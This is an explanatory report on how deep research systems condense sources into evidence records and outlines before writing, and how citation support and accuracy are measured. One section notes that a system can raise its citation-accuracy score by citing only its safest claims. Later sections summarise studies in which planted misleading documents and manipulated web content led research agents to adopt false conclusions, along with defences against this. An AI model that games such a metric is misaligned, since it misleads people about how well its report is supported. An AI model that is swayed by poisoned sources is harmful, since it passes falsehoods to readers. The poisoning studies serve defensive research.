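# Two-Stage Drafting of Long Reports: Factual Grounding and Citation Accuracy

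## How two-stage drafting works and how its accuracy is measured

A deep research system is an AI system that searches many sources and writes a long cited report on request. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, and academic groups have published open versions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, surveyed the field and divided the work into four stages: planning, developing search questions, exploring the web, and generating the report. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation is a simpler process in which a program fetches some documents and a language model answers from them. A deep research system searches the web repeatedly and uses its early findings to guide later searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as reconciling sources and organising them into a consistent report, rather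 than looking up rare facts.

Many of these systems draft the report in two stages, first condensing what they found into short points and then expanding the points into prose. The first stage produces evidence records and analytical points. An evidence record is a stored item from one source, usually a quotation or data point, with an identifier and the source's address. An analytical point is a short statement of a finding or inference based on one or more evidence records. The second stage expands an analytical outline, which arranges the points into sections. Each conversion can change a claim's meaning by dropping a condition, changing a number or strengthening the wording. Any such change between source and report is called drift.

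### Why designers separate condensing from writing

The most obvious reason is the volume of material. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saved 112 web pages for an average task and extracted about 67,000 tokens of evidence from them (a token is a word or part of a word). Its outline ran to about 4,900 tokens, about a fourteenth of the evidence, and its finished report to about 26,000, more than five times the outline. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long investigation can overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Reading and writing then compete for the same space.

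A model may also use a long input badly even when the input fits. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, question answering and coding and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. When the problems were lengthened to 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out the evidence word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space also reduced accuracy, but by very different amounts. At the same length, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o lost one. These models are now old, so the size of the effect in current ones is uncertain. The study's remedy is a small-scale version of two-stage drafting, in which the model first recites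 the relevant evidence and then answers from the recitation. This raised GPT-4o's score on a long-context test by up to 4%.

The other reason is organisation. Zhu and colleagues observed that a report written in one go tends to read "like a mere list of facts", with little explanation or analysis. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing two versions of their writing model. One received the entire bank of evidence, while the other received only the evidence that the outline assigned to the current section. The selective version wrote longer reports and scored higher on readability (49.8 against 43.8) and insight (50.0 against 42.7). More of its citations also held up (93.4% against 86.7%). Both versions used evidence that a model had already condensed, so the experiment supports choosing evidence section by section but does not show how much condensing contributes by itself.

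Well before 2020, text-generation programs often used one component to select and order the content and another to write the sentences. Cited answers came from a separate line of work. Nakano and colleagues (2021) and Menick and colleagues (2022) built language models that answered questions from retrieved text and cited it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, name both among the forerunners of the first commercial AI search engines. Systems such as STORM (2024), which outlines a Wikipedia-like article before writing it, and the deep research products that followed combined planning with citation. Recent systems still separate planning from writing. In *ViDR* (2026), the outline's bullets state concrete claims with citation identifiers, and the writing model receives only the evidence indexed to the current section. In *Incremental Open-Ended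 Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), the writing agent reads through a store of evidence and maps chapters to it before drafting them.

### One claim from source to sentence

In an invented example of a correct run, a system preparing a report on health care waiting times finds an account of a trial at 12 clinics.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | "Waiting times at the 12 clinics fell from 50 to 43 minutes over 8 weeks. The trial had no control group." |
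| Evidence record | Identifier E17; the address of the trial report; both sentences, quoted in full |
| Analytical point | Waits fell 14% in an uncontrolled 12-clinic trial (E17) |
| Finished sentence | Over 8 weeks, waiting times at the 12 clinics in one trial fell by 14%, from 50 to 43 minutes, though the trial had no control group (citation to the trial report) |

The evidence record only copies the source. The analytical point includes a figure that is not in the source but can be calculated from it: (50 − 43) ÷ 50 = 0.14. The point also shortens the source's second sentence to one word, "uncontrolled", which is important because without comparison clinics nobody can tell whether waits would have fallen anyway. The writing model spells out what the word means in the finished sentence.

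The finished sentence also gives the two waiting times and the eight weeks, none of which is in the analytical point. The writing model can recover them only by opening record E17. WebWeaver allows this because its writing model retrieves evidence records before drafting each section. Other systems pass on only the condensed text. *Question-Driven Multilingual Retrieval and Report Generation* (Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi, 2026) describes one such pipeline, built for a 2025 evaluation of report-writing systems. A model generates questions that the report should answer and writes up to three sentences on each, citing one document per sentence. It is then prompted to turn these answers into a report without adding outside information. Given only the analytical point about the clinics, this pipeline could still state the 14% fall correctly, but it could not give the waiting times of 50 and 43 minutes.

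### Existence, support and truth

Someone checking the clinic sentence could ask whether the cited trial report exists, whether it supports the sentence, or whether waits at those clinics really fell by 14%. People often treat these as a single question of "accuracy", although each needs its own test.

Software can do much of the work of checking whether a cited source exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that 10 models and deep research systems cited. They classed an address as hallucinated if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, held no copy from any date. Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses met that definition. They classed an address as stale if it failed to load but had an archived copy, which means a real page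 has gone offline. The method can mistake a real page for an invented one if the page fails to load and the archive never saved it. It also does not check what the pages say, so an address that passes may still lead to a document about something else.

A source supports a claim if someone who reads only the source could conclude that the claim is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave this idea its standard form in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In their test, a source passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows for some reasoning. A passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. The 14% in the clinic example passes for the same reason. "The trial cut waits by 14%" would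 fail because the source offers no basis for concluding that the trial caused the fall.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their test and treated source quality as a separate matter. If staff at the 12 clinics had recorded the times wrongly, the finished sentence would be false, but its citation would still support it. A true sentence can also cite a page that never mentions its claim. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading sources lead deep research systems to false conclusions, and a system that cites such sources faithfully would still pass a test of support. Of the three, truth also takes the most work to establish. In *DeepFact* (2026), a study of claims from deep research reports, experts reached 90.9% accuracy only after three additional rounds of auditing, and the best automatic checker reached 83.4%.

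### Recall, precision and accuracy

Most published figures concern support, and they come from three related measures. Liu and colleagues defined two of them:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support ÷ claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Under the strict standard used in the evaluation, every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even one that seems obvious. Low recall means that statements lack supporting citations, and low precision means that citations don't support the statements they are attached to. A system that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

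Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, a widely used set of test tasks for deep research systems, introduced the remaining measure. They break a report into pairs, each made up of one claim and one page cited for it, and calculate for each task:

citation accuracy = pairs in which the page supports the claim ÷ all pairs

The published score is the average over all tasks, and a report with no citations scores zero. A short report therefore counts as much as a long one. If the only pair in one report passes and 50 of the 100 pairs in another pass, the average is 75%, even though only 51 of all 101 pairs passed.

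Suppose a report makes 10 claims that need a citation. Eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, and accuracy is the same because each citation forms exactly one pair. The rest of the table shows what happens if the system removes citations without changing the text.

| The same 10 claims, with | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
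|---|---|---|---|
| 8 citations, 6 of them sound | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| the 2 unsound citations removed | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| only 1 sound citation left | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rises to 100% even though the report gives readers no more support than before, and far less in the last row. The calculation leaves out uncited claims, so a system can score well by citing only its safest statements. Giving uncited reports a score of zero does not prevent this, because one sound citation is enough to avoid the zero.

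Precision and accuracy can also differ. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but the two together do, so both citations count towards precision. DeepResearch Bench tests each page separately, so both claim-page pairs fail if the whole sentence is treated as one claim. Where a model places its citations can therefore change the score. Zhu and colleagues attribute their system's lower accuracy with GPT-5 to that model's tendency to group citations at the end of a paragraph.

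Real systems also show the gap between recall and precision. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had human annotators check four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (recall), while 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Those products are long out of date, but the precision figure alone would have made their sentences look much better supported than they were.

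DeepResearch Bench partly compensates by also reporting effective citations, the average number of supported pairs per task. In its original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool had an accuracy of 94.0% and 9.8 effective citations per task, while Google's deep research product, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 81.4% and 111.2. The Google reports therefore contained more faulty citations, but also about eleven times as many supported ones. Neither metric measures how many claims had no citation.

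Citation measures don't measure what a report left out. Factual coverage, the share of the required information that a report includes, needs a separate score. Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi compared their question-based pipeline with one that extracts single facts from documents and groups them by theme before writing. The question-based pipeline had better coverage (0.56 against 0.44), and the fact-grouping pipeline had better citation support (0.80 against 0.71). They attribute the difference to the number of documents each pipeline drew on. Using ten per question, as the question-based pipeline did, brings in more information, while using one, as the fact-grouping pipeline did, keeps each statement closer to its source. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the pipelines also differed in other ways.

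### DeepResearch Bench and its two scores

DeepResearch Bench consists of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues started from 96,147 questions that people had asked a chatbot with web search, picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research, and matched the benchmark's mix of topics to the mix in those questions. Specialists with a doctorate or more than five years of experience then wrote the tasks. Each system's reports receive two sets of scores, RACE for quality and FACT for citations.

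RACE grades reports on comprehensiveness, depth of insight, adherence to instructions, and readability. For each task, a judge model weights these four dimensions and writes detailed criteria for them. It then grades the report side by side with a reference report, because judges given one report at a time tended to give everything high marks. The final score is the report's grade divided by the sum of both grades, usually multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 means the report matched the reference. A report graded 9 against a reference graded 8 would score 52.9, which helps explain why the leading systems' scores are so close. The original reference reports came from Google's deep research product. To check the judge, Du and colleagues asked experts to grade reports from four systems on 50 tasks. When two reports were compared, RACE's preference matched the experts' in 71.3% of cases, slightly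 more often than the experts agreed with one another (68.4%).

FACT produces the citation accuracy and effective citation figures. A language model lists each claim in a report with the web address cited for it, and merges claims that state the same fact from the same page. A program then fetches the text of each page, and the model checks whether that text supports the claim. On a sample of 100 pairs of claims and pages, the model's judgment matched that of human annotators on 96% of the pairs the annotators considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

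Before RACE grading, a cleaning step removes the citations from the report because long or complicated citation formats can distort the judge's marks. The RACE score therefore does not measure whether the citations are accurate, and it can differ sharply from the citation accuracy score. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, an open system from the software company LangChain, running on GPT-5, scored 50.6 on RACE and 34.7% on citation accuracy. In the original results, Perplexity's deep research product scored 42.3 on RACE and 90.2% on citation accuracy.

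Gemini 2.5 models judged all of these results. In May 2026, with Google about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, the maintainers of DeepResearch Bench switched to GPT-5.5 for RACE and GPT-5.4-mini for FACT. They put results from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards because rankings are directly comparable only under the same judge.

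## Extracting evidence from the sources

The first condensing step turns web pages or documents into evidence records. In WebWeaver, as Li and colleagues describe it, a search engine returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a language model uses the titles and snippets to choose which pages to open. For each opened page, a model summarizes whatever is relevant to the search and extracts quotations and data points. The summary goes to the planning model, which uses it to decide what to look for next. The quotations and data points go into the evidence store under an identifier.

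Information can be lost at each step. The model may never open a relevant page with an uninformative title, and a promising title does not show who produced the page. In WebWeaver's published example, a report on Parkinson's disease, one stored summary states that brain-stimulation surgery "offers significant benefits" and describes the support available to patients with implants made by Boston Scientific. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the company wrote the page.

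An identifier is useful only if it leads back to text that the system has read. The instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research systems, allow citations only to pages that the system opened, which rules out search results, failed visits and invented identifiers. *DeepWriter* (Mao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for writing professional documents, stores each passage's file name, page number and position on the page, so readers can check a claim without searching the whole document.

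A record also needs the conditions that apply to its numbers. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers a test for single claims that also works for records. A claim is self-contained if a reader can understand it alone and it means the same as it did in its original setting. In the clinic example, "Waiting times fell from 50 to 43 minutes" fails because it doesn't say where. Adding "at the 12 clinics" and "over 8 weeks" gives the place and period, but the record still omits the source's warning that the trial had no control group.

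### What each kind of record can lose

Systems store evidence as verbatim extracts, summaries of one document, or syntheses of several. The table shows how each could misrepresent the clinic trial. The last row adds a hypothetical second trial, which did have a control group and found a fall of 3%.

| Kind of record | Faulty example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extract | "Waiting times at the 12 clinics fell from 50 to 43 minutes over 8 weeks." | The next sentence, about the missing control group, is gone |
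| Summary of one document | The intervention cuts clinic waits by 14% | The 12 clinics and 8 weeks are gone, and the record now claims a cause |
| Synthesis of several documents | Controlled trials show waits falling by 3% to 14% | Only the trial that found 3% had a control group |

Verbatim extracts are the easiest to check because software can search the source for them. But models don't always copy accurately. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to ten veterinary articles per question and told them to back each claim with an excerpt. The share of excerpts that matched the cited source word for word ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4.

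Looser matching avoids rejecting a quotation just because a comma differs. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are original, computes a similarity ratio of 2*M* ÷ *T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in the two passages. It accepts a quotation if a confidence score based on such matches exceeds 0.6. This kind of measure can miss a reversal of meaning. If a model copied "The trial had no control group" as "The trial had a control group", five of the six words would match, giving a ratio of 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. Some systems therefore also check the meaning, as *VeriTrace* (2026) does before it stores a finding.

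A model can also identify the relevant sentences and have a program fetch them, so that it doesn't have to copy any text itself. *S2G-RAG* (2026) tested this on questions that require evidence from more than one document. The fetched sentences led to more correct answers than model-written summaries did. They were also longer, at about 35% of the original word count, compared with 19% for one of the summarising methods.

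Summaries of a single document tend to leave out the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about a specific group into statements about a whole category, past tense into present, or descriptions into recommendations. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did so least. Summaries were more likely to contain broad conclusions when the prompt asked for accuracy. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the rates may not hold today.

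The cleanest test of record types comes from a system for remembering long conversations rather than writing reports. In *Fidelity Before Structure*, An (2026) changed only what the system stored, keeping the search method, the answering model and the judge fixed. When the system stored passages of the conversation word for word, it answered 43.9% of one set of questions correctly and 67.4% of another. When it stored facts that a model had extracted from the conversation, it answered 28.0% and 45.4% correctly. In An's example of what condensing loses, a programmer asks to "use type hints everywhere" (type hints are notes in code about the kind of data it handles), and a summary records only a preference for type hints, leaving out "everywhere".

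Each extracted fact in An's system came with a supporting quotation, so much of the loss was probably due to details the extractor never recorded. Extraction did well when each fact was planted in the conversation as one clear statement. Storing passages and extracted facts together was about as accurate as storing passages alone, which suggests that adding extracted facts does little harm, though replacing the passages with them does a good deal.

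Direct comparisons of faithfulness also favour extracts. In *EffComp* (2026), three models judged whether shortened texts followed fully from the originals. On average they rejected 25% of the texts shortened by extraction, and 34% and 53% of those produced by two rewriting methods. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), extracts were the most faithful, but rewritten summaries came closer to the reference answers. Extracting first and then writing from the extracts kept most of the faithfulness and came closer to those answers than extracts alone.

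A synthesis can also wrongly attribute a property of one source to another, as happens with "controlled" in the table. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that one system made far more mistakes when summarizing several documents than when summarizing one. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that unsupported content was common in multi-document summaries and more likely towards the end.

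### How an exact quotation can mislead

Text copied exactly from a source can still mislead readers. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 1,600 summaries that 16 programs made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from 100 news articles. Human annotators found at least one misleading feature in 30.3% of them.

According to one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but do leave their trash, so an Indian army team planned a clean-up. Two programs summarized the article using only its words, and both changed its meaning. One copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the team but left out the trash mentioned between them, which made it seem that the team was going because most climbers fail. The other placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which made it seem that the climbers had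 died cleaning up, when they had died trying to reach the peak.

The most common fault, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with no clear referent. In 10.7%, a sentence depended on a missing adjacent sentence, for example by starting with "but". Words that referred to the wrong thing (3.9%) and false connections between fragments (1.1%) were rarer but more serious, because they made the summary state something the article did not. Another 4.9% misled readers in other ways, such as one-sided selection.

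These programs are older than the language models in current research systems, and they worked on news articles, so the 30.3% is not an estimate for deep research. But if a record omits the sentence that explains a quotation, a writing model that sees only the record still has to guess. Searching the source for the quotation will not reveal the problem, and the five automatic measures that Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried agreed poorly with the annotators. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) addresses a related weakness in citation checking by replacing the usual yes-or-no judgment with five levels, to identify claims that appear in the source but have lost a critical qualifier.

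The simplest program in the study, which copied the first three sentences of each article, had the fewest faults because neighbouring sentences usually explain one another. For the same reason, an evidence store can keep the sentences around a quotation, as record E17 does in the clinic example. Rewriting the quotation to restore the missing references is less dependable. A simple program that Zhang, Wan and Bansal wrote for this purpose corrected only 16 of 28 wrong references, and any rewriting can introduce further drift.

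### EviReport and the value of extracting facts first

Most of these experiments end with the record or a short answer. *EviReport* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what fact extraction contributes to a finished report. Its system writes about progress towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a subject that involves many numbers and maps. The system searches a fixed collection of about 110,000 research papers and 700 reports and official documents, which the team divided into roughly two million passages. Each passage keeps the title of its document and the headings above it.

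The system first assembles evidence packages, starting from a knowledge graph. This database links each official indicator to case studies, and each case study to its datasets and methods. For instance, the indicator for urban land use is linked to a study of Chinese cities, which is linked to the land-cover data and statistical yearbook it used. For each relevant case, the system retrieves passages that match the linked items, and a model summarises their key facts, numbers and gaps. The links and the summary form one package. Because a package can combine several passages, it carries the risks of a synthesis, but the system retrieves original passages again when it writes.

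Two models then use the packages to plan the report. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, drafts a broad plan. A chat model turns the plan into a detailed outline that lists the points each chapter must cover.

For each section, the model lists at least ten specific facts from the retrieved passages, each with its source number. It drafts the section from those facts, identifies what is still missing, and writes a new search query. The system adds the results to its material and repeats the cycle, up to three times in all.

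The drafting step is instructed to write only from the facts, but it also receives the retrieved passages and can still draw on them. The published prompt asks for the fact list and the chapter in a single response. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having the model list the evidence before it writes, much like the recitation that helped GPT-4o with long inputs.

To test the system, the team generated reports on eight topics. A language model with web search, Qwen-Max, checked the claims in each report. To measure factual coverage, the team prepared 40 questions per topic from expert reports, and a model tried to answer them using only the generated report:

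coverage score = 0.25 × share of questions the report can answer + 0.75 × share answered correctly

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. The table gives the results for each version of EviReport. The last column shows how many of the expert reports' key figures, such as maps and charts, also appeared in the generated reports.

| Version | Verified facts per report | Factual accuracy | Coverage score | Expert figures included |
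|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.5 | 96.9% | 0.396 | 79% |
| No fact extraction | 52.8 | 83.5% | 0.221 | 63% |
| No knowledge graph | 67.5 | 90.5% | 0.180 | 45% |
| No image search by caption | 76.9 | 92.7% | 0.354 | 58% |
| Outline by chat model only | 71 | 91.4% | 0.322 | 58% |
| Outline by reasoning model only | 73 | 95.2% | 0.203 | 54% |

Removing fact extraction reduced accuracy the most. The figures imply that about ten claims per report then failed the check, compared with two or three in the full system, even though the reports contained fewer claims. Removing the knowledge graph reduced coverage the most, which makes sense because a model cannot extract facts from passages it never receives. For outlining, the chat model alone produced reports that covered more, the reasoning model alone produced more accurate ones, and the combination did better on both measures.

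Running the loop three times instead of once raised verified facts from 61.3 to 78.5 per report and accuracy from 93.2% to 96.9%. Five rounds raised the number of facts to 82.5, but accuracy fell to 93.7%. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With DeepSeek V3.1, accuracy was about one percentage point lower, and coverage was also lower (0.351).

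These figures rest on narrow evidence. Four of the eight topics concern food and farming, and there are so few reports that the smaller differences could be chance. The verifier is a language model and can make mistakes. It checks claims against the web rather than the cited source, so the 96.9% does not measure citation accuracy. The full system's reports still led to correct answers for only 32.5% of the coverage questions.

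Comparisons with other systems are weaker evidence still, because the systems did not all use the same collection. OpenAI's deep research product reached 88.5% accuracy but a coverage score of only 0.111. It lacked EviReport's specialised library, which apparently contained many of the figures used in the expert reports. The paper's abstract reports a 2.16-fold gain in coverage, but the gain over the strongest competitor, a writing system called WriteHERE that scored 0.253, is about 1.57-fold. The ablations are better evidence for fact extraction because every version drew on the same collection.

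### False statements in the sources

Extracting facts first can reduce a model's own errors, but it also copies a source's false statements into the report. Web searches routinely return unreliable pages. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that 4.3% of a sample of 8,933 top-ranked results came from content farms or similar sites. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), sites with user-posted content supplied 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open research systems retrieved.

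*Is Deep Research Reliable?* measured how often such material changes a report's conclusions. The researchers added documents supporting a false conclusion to the sources available to two open systems, each running on three models. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was added. Adding more made little difference. Documents that looked like research papers were the most persuasive, and documents attributed to prominent institutions were generally more persuasive than those attributed to obscure ones.

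The average adoption rate was lower for documents present from the start (40.5%) than for those that appeared just before the final synthesis (85.5%), perhaps because continued research gives a system time to find contrary evidence. Compressing documents may also give some unintended protection. WebThinker, which compresses what it retrieves before drafting, adopted the false conclusion in 55.0% of cases, compared with 67.0% for DeerFlow, which passes retrieved documents to its writer. The researchers suggest that compression sometimes discards the false material, but in some runs that material remained and appeared in the draft.

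The models could recognise the falsehoods when asked to look for them. Before the experiment, five models with web search had classified every document as misleading, and three of those five then powered the research systems that adopted the documents' false claims. Telling DeerFlow to corroborate important claims reduced adoption of the false claims from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having another agent check the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. That agent searched the same contaminated material, which may explain why adoption did not fall further.

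Models vary widely in their susceptibility to manipulated web content. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models and found that such content succeeded in 0.0% of cases with the most resistant model and 31.4% with the least. A system can also avoid the open web. Mao and colleagues gave DeepWriter a curated collection because they considered web content too unreliable. But a fixed collection goes out of date, a limitation that Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge for EviReport.

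Researchers have also tried to score the quality of sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) looks up each cited site in a list of about 8,000 credibility ratings and adds categories such as government sites and social media. The calculation excludes unrated sites, and site-wide ratings cannot identify a false page on a reputable site. *Verified Misguidance* instead assesses whether a source suits the question. For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in high-stakes subjects as in others.

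Models struggle to make finer judgments of credibility themselves. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests them on an artificial internet in which every site has a known credibility score. The test leaves out sites of medium credibility because, in pilot experiments, models had trouble telling them from good and bad ones. A system that searches the real web has to judge sites of medium credibility too.

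## Making the outline before, during or after the search

A system that stores evidence also needs an outline to arrange it. Some systems write the outline before they search, some write it afterwards, and some revise it as they search. The choice affects how well sources support the finished report, because the outline guides what the system looks for and determines what the writing model must cover.

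If the system reporting on clinic waiting times writes its outline first, it may include a section on patients' health because reports on health care usually have one. If no source covers that subject, the writing model has to leave the section thin, fill it from memory or misapply a source about something else. Outlining after a single search avoids empty sections but limits the report to whatever that search returned. If the clinics hired extra nurses and the search missed this, nothing in the outline would prompt the system to look for it. A system that keeps revising its outline can add a section on staffing as soon as a source mentions the nurses. But almost every source mentions something new, so the outline may keep growing indefinitely.

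### What models can outline from memory

Models know enough to outline most subjects in general terms. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared generated outlines with the headings of 100 Wikipedia articles, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Outlines that GPT-4 wrote from an article's title alone scored 87.7% for coverage of the headings, on a measure that gives credit for similar wording. But they included only 34.8% of the people, places and other named things in those headings. Giving GPT-4 the results of one search raised the two figures to 89.6% and 42.4%. Search results lowered GPT-3.5's coverage of the headings from 80.2% to 73.6%, apparently because the older model struggled with unorganised material.

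A model may also misidentify the subject altogether. *RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LK-99, a material that some researchers claimed was a room-temperature superconductor. In the example, one model mistakes LK-99 for a robotic arm, and a second model, playing an expert, then describes how many ways the arm can move. The RAPID system therefore searches the web before making an outline. It also looks up the outlines of similar Wikipedia articles to use as examples. After further searches, a model adds or deletes sections, though it is given only the titles of the new sources.

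With GPT-4o, an automatic checker judged 48.8% of the factual claims in RAPID's articles correct, compared with 45.6% for STORM, Shao and colleagues' system. With two other models, the gap was about seven points. The improvement may come from RAPID's planning of the order in which it writes sections, which lets later sections draw on earlier ones, rather than from its better starting outline. Without that plan, RAPID scored 45.0% with GPT-4o, no better than STORM.

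### STORM and its shaky links

STORM is an early system that researches a subject, outlines it and then writes section by section. It first reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related subjects, and a model uses them to derive up to five perspectives. For the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics, one perspective might be an event planner's, who would ask about transport and budgets. A sixth perspective covers basic facts. For each perspective, a model playing a Wikipedia writer questions a model playing an expert for up to five rounds. The expert answers from web pages, after a filter removes sources that Wikipedia's guidelines treat as unreliable.

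The model next drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the conversations. For each section, a program picks out the collected documents that most resemble the section's headings, and the model writes the section from them, with citations. It writes all the sections in parallel, then deletes repetition and adds an introduction.

The outline made a large difference. When Shao and colleagues had the model write directly from the conversations, the generated article included only 7.4% of the names in the human-written one, down from 14.1%. A judge model's rating for relevance fell from 4.45 to 3.35 out of 5, but its rating for organisation barely changed.

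According to a small checking model, the cited sources supported 84.8% of STORM's sentences. One of the researchers then read the unsupported sentences in ten articles. The most common fault was an unjustified link between pieces of information. For instance, an article on the Hawaiian town of Lahaina said that religion had always been the most important part of life there, but cited a page about religion in Hawaii that never mentions Lahaina. Other sentences paraphrased a source inaccurately. One said that workers completed the Crimean Bridge in June 2020, when the source said only that the bridge opened to freight trains that month and had carried a passenger train the previous December. A few cited irrelevant sources, such as a guide to the video game *Battlefield 2042* in the article on LK-99.

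Ten experienced Wikipedia editors noticed similar problems when they compared 20 of STORM's articles with articles from a simpler system, which outlined after one search and then searched again for each section. They rated STORM's articles better organised (4.00 against 3.25 out of 7) but no easier to verify (3.80 against 3.85). Their most common complaints were emotional or biased wording (12 mentions) and unrelated material (11), including a long digression about the rock band KISS in an article on an Australian football final. In a summary of the project, Shao and colleagues conclude that the main challenge is "red herrings", meaning shaky links and irrelevant content, rather than invented facts.

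STORM's thorough research may contribute to the problem. It collected about 100 sources per article, compared with 54 when the model asked questions without perspectives and 40 when it asked them all at once instead of in conversation. More sources improve the outline, but they also give the writing model more unrelated facts to connect. Matching documents to headings by similarity probably adds to the risk, since a page on Hawaiian religion closely resembles a heading about religion in Lahaina.

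### Grouping the evidence before outlining

*ConvergeWriter* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that STORM still plans too early, because the model writes its questions and draft outline before anyone knows what evidence exists. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe STORM as a system that searches first, and each description fits part of the process.

ConvergeWriter makes its outline only after the search is over. A model suggests keywords for the topic, searches Wikipedia and discards irrelevant articles. It then reads the remaining articles for further keywords and searches once more. A program converts each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups articles whose numbers are close together. It tries sorting the articles into different numbers of groups and keeps the grouping with the clearest separation. A model summarises each article and then each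 group, and writes the outline from the group summaries. Every section except the introduction and conclusion must correspond to exactly one group, and the writing model receives only the articles in that group.

To measure factual support, Ji and colleagues retrieved the two documents in the collection most similar to each paragraph of a finished article. A model then judged whether at least one of them supported the paragraph. The table gives the share of paragraphs that passed. Only the larger model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned at length before answering.

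| System | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| ConvergeWriter | 80.1% | 70.5% |
| OmniThink, which explores a growing tree of subtopics | 53.9% | 43.2% |
| One search, no outline | 36.7% | 62.0% |
| STORM | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| Search, outline, then a new search for each section | 7.1% | 2.1% |

ConvergeWriter scores highest with both models and beats STORM by a very large margin, but the test is loose. A paragraph passes if a document is relevant to it and doesn't contradict it, so a passing paragraph may still contain details found in no source. The document also doesn't have to be one the paragraph cites, so the figures don't measure citation accuracy.

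The order of work may not explain the whole lead either, because longer articles give a model more room to go beyond its sources. With the larger model, the system that wrote no outline came second. Its articles were less than half as long as ConvergeWriter's, while the worst-performing system wrote articles three times as long.

Ji and colleagues also tested a version that split the documents into five equal parts in the order they arrived, instead of grouping them by meaning. The average quality rating fell from 4.86 to 4.58 out of 5, mostly because the articles seemed less original. They did not report how many paragraphs had support in this version, so the improvement in support could come from the grouping, from searching before outlining, or from limiting each section to its own documents.

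That limit also has a drawback, because each document belongs to only one group. If the program put the clinic trial in a group about staffing, the writing model would not receive it for the section on waiting times. The second search widens the evidence, but the system still cannot fill a gap that becomes visible only once it has an outline.

### Revising the outline during the search

WebWeaver's planning model can search again after writing an outline. At each step it searches, writes or revises the outline, or stops. It works from the page summaries rather than the evidence store, which Li and colleagues call a memory bank. After each subsection of the outline, the planner lists the identifiers of the evidence records the writing model should fetch. An entry in the clinic report might read "Changes in waiting times (E17)".

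The identifiers also make gaps visible. The planner is instructed to search again for any subsection without one and then update the outline. It is also instructed to merge subsections with similar content and combine their identifiers, which should limit repetition. However, because the planner writes only headings, an identifier shows where a record belongs but not which claim it supports.

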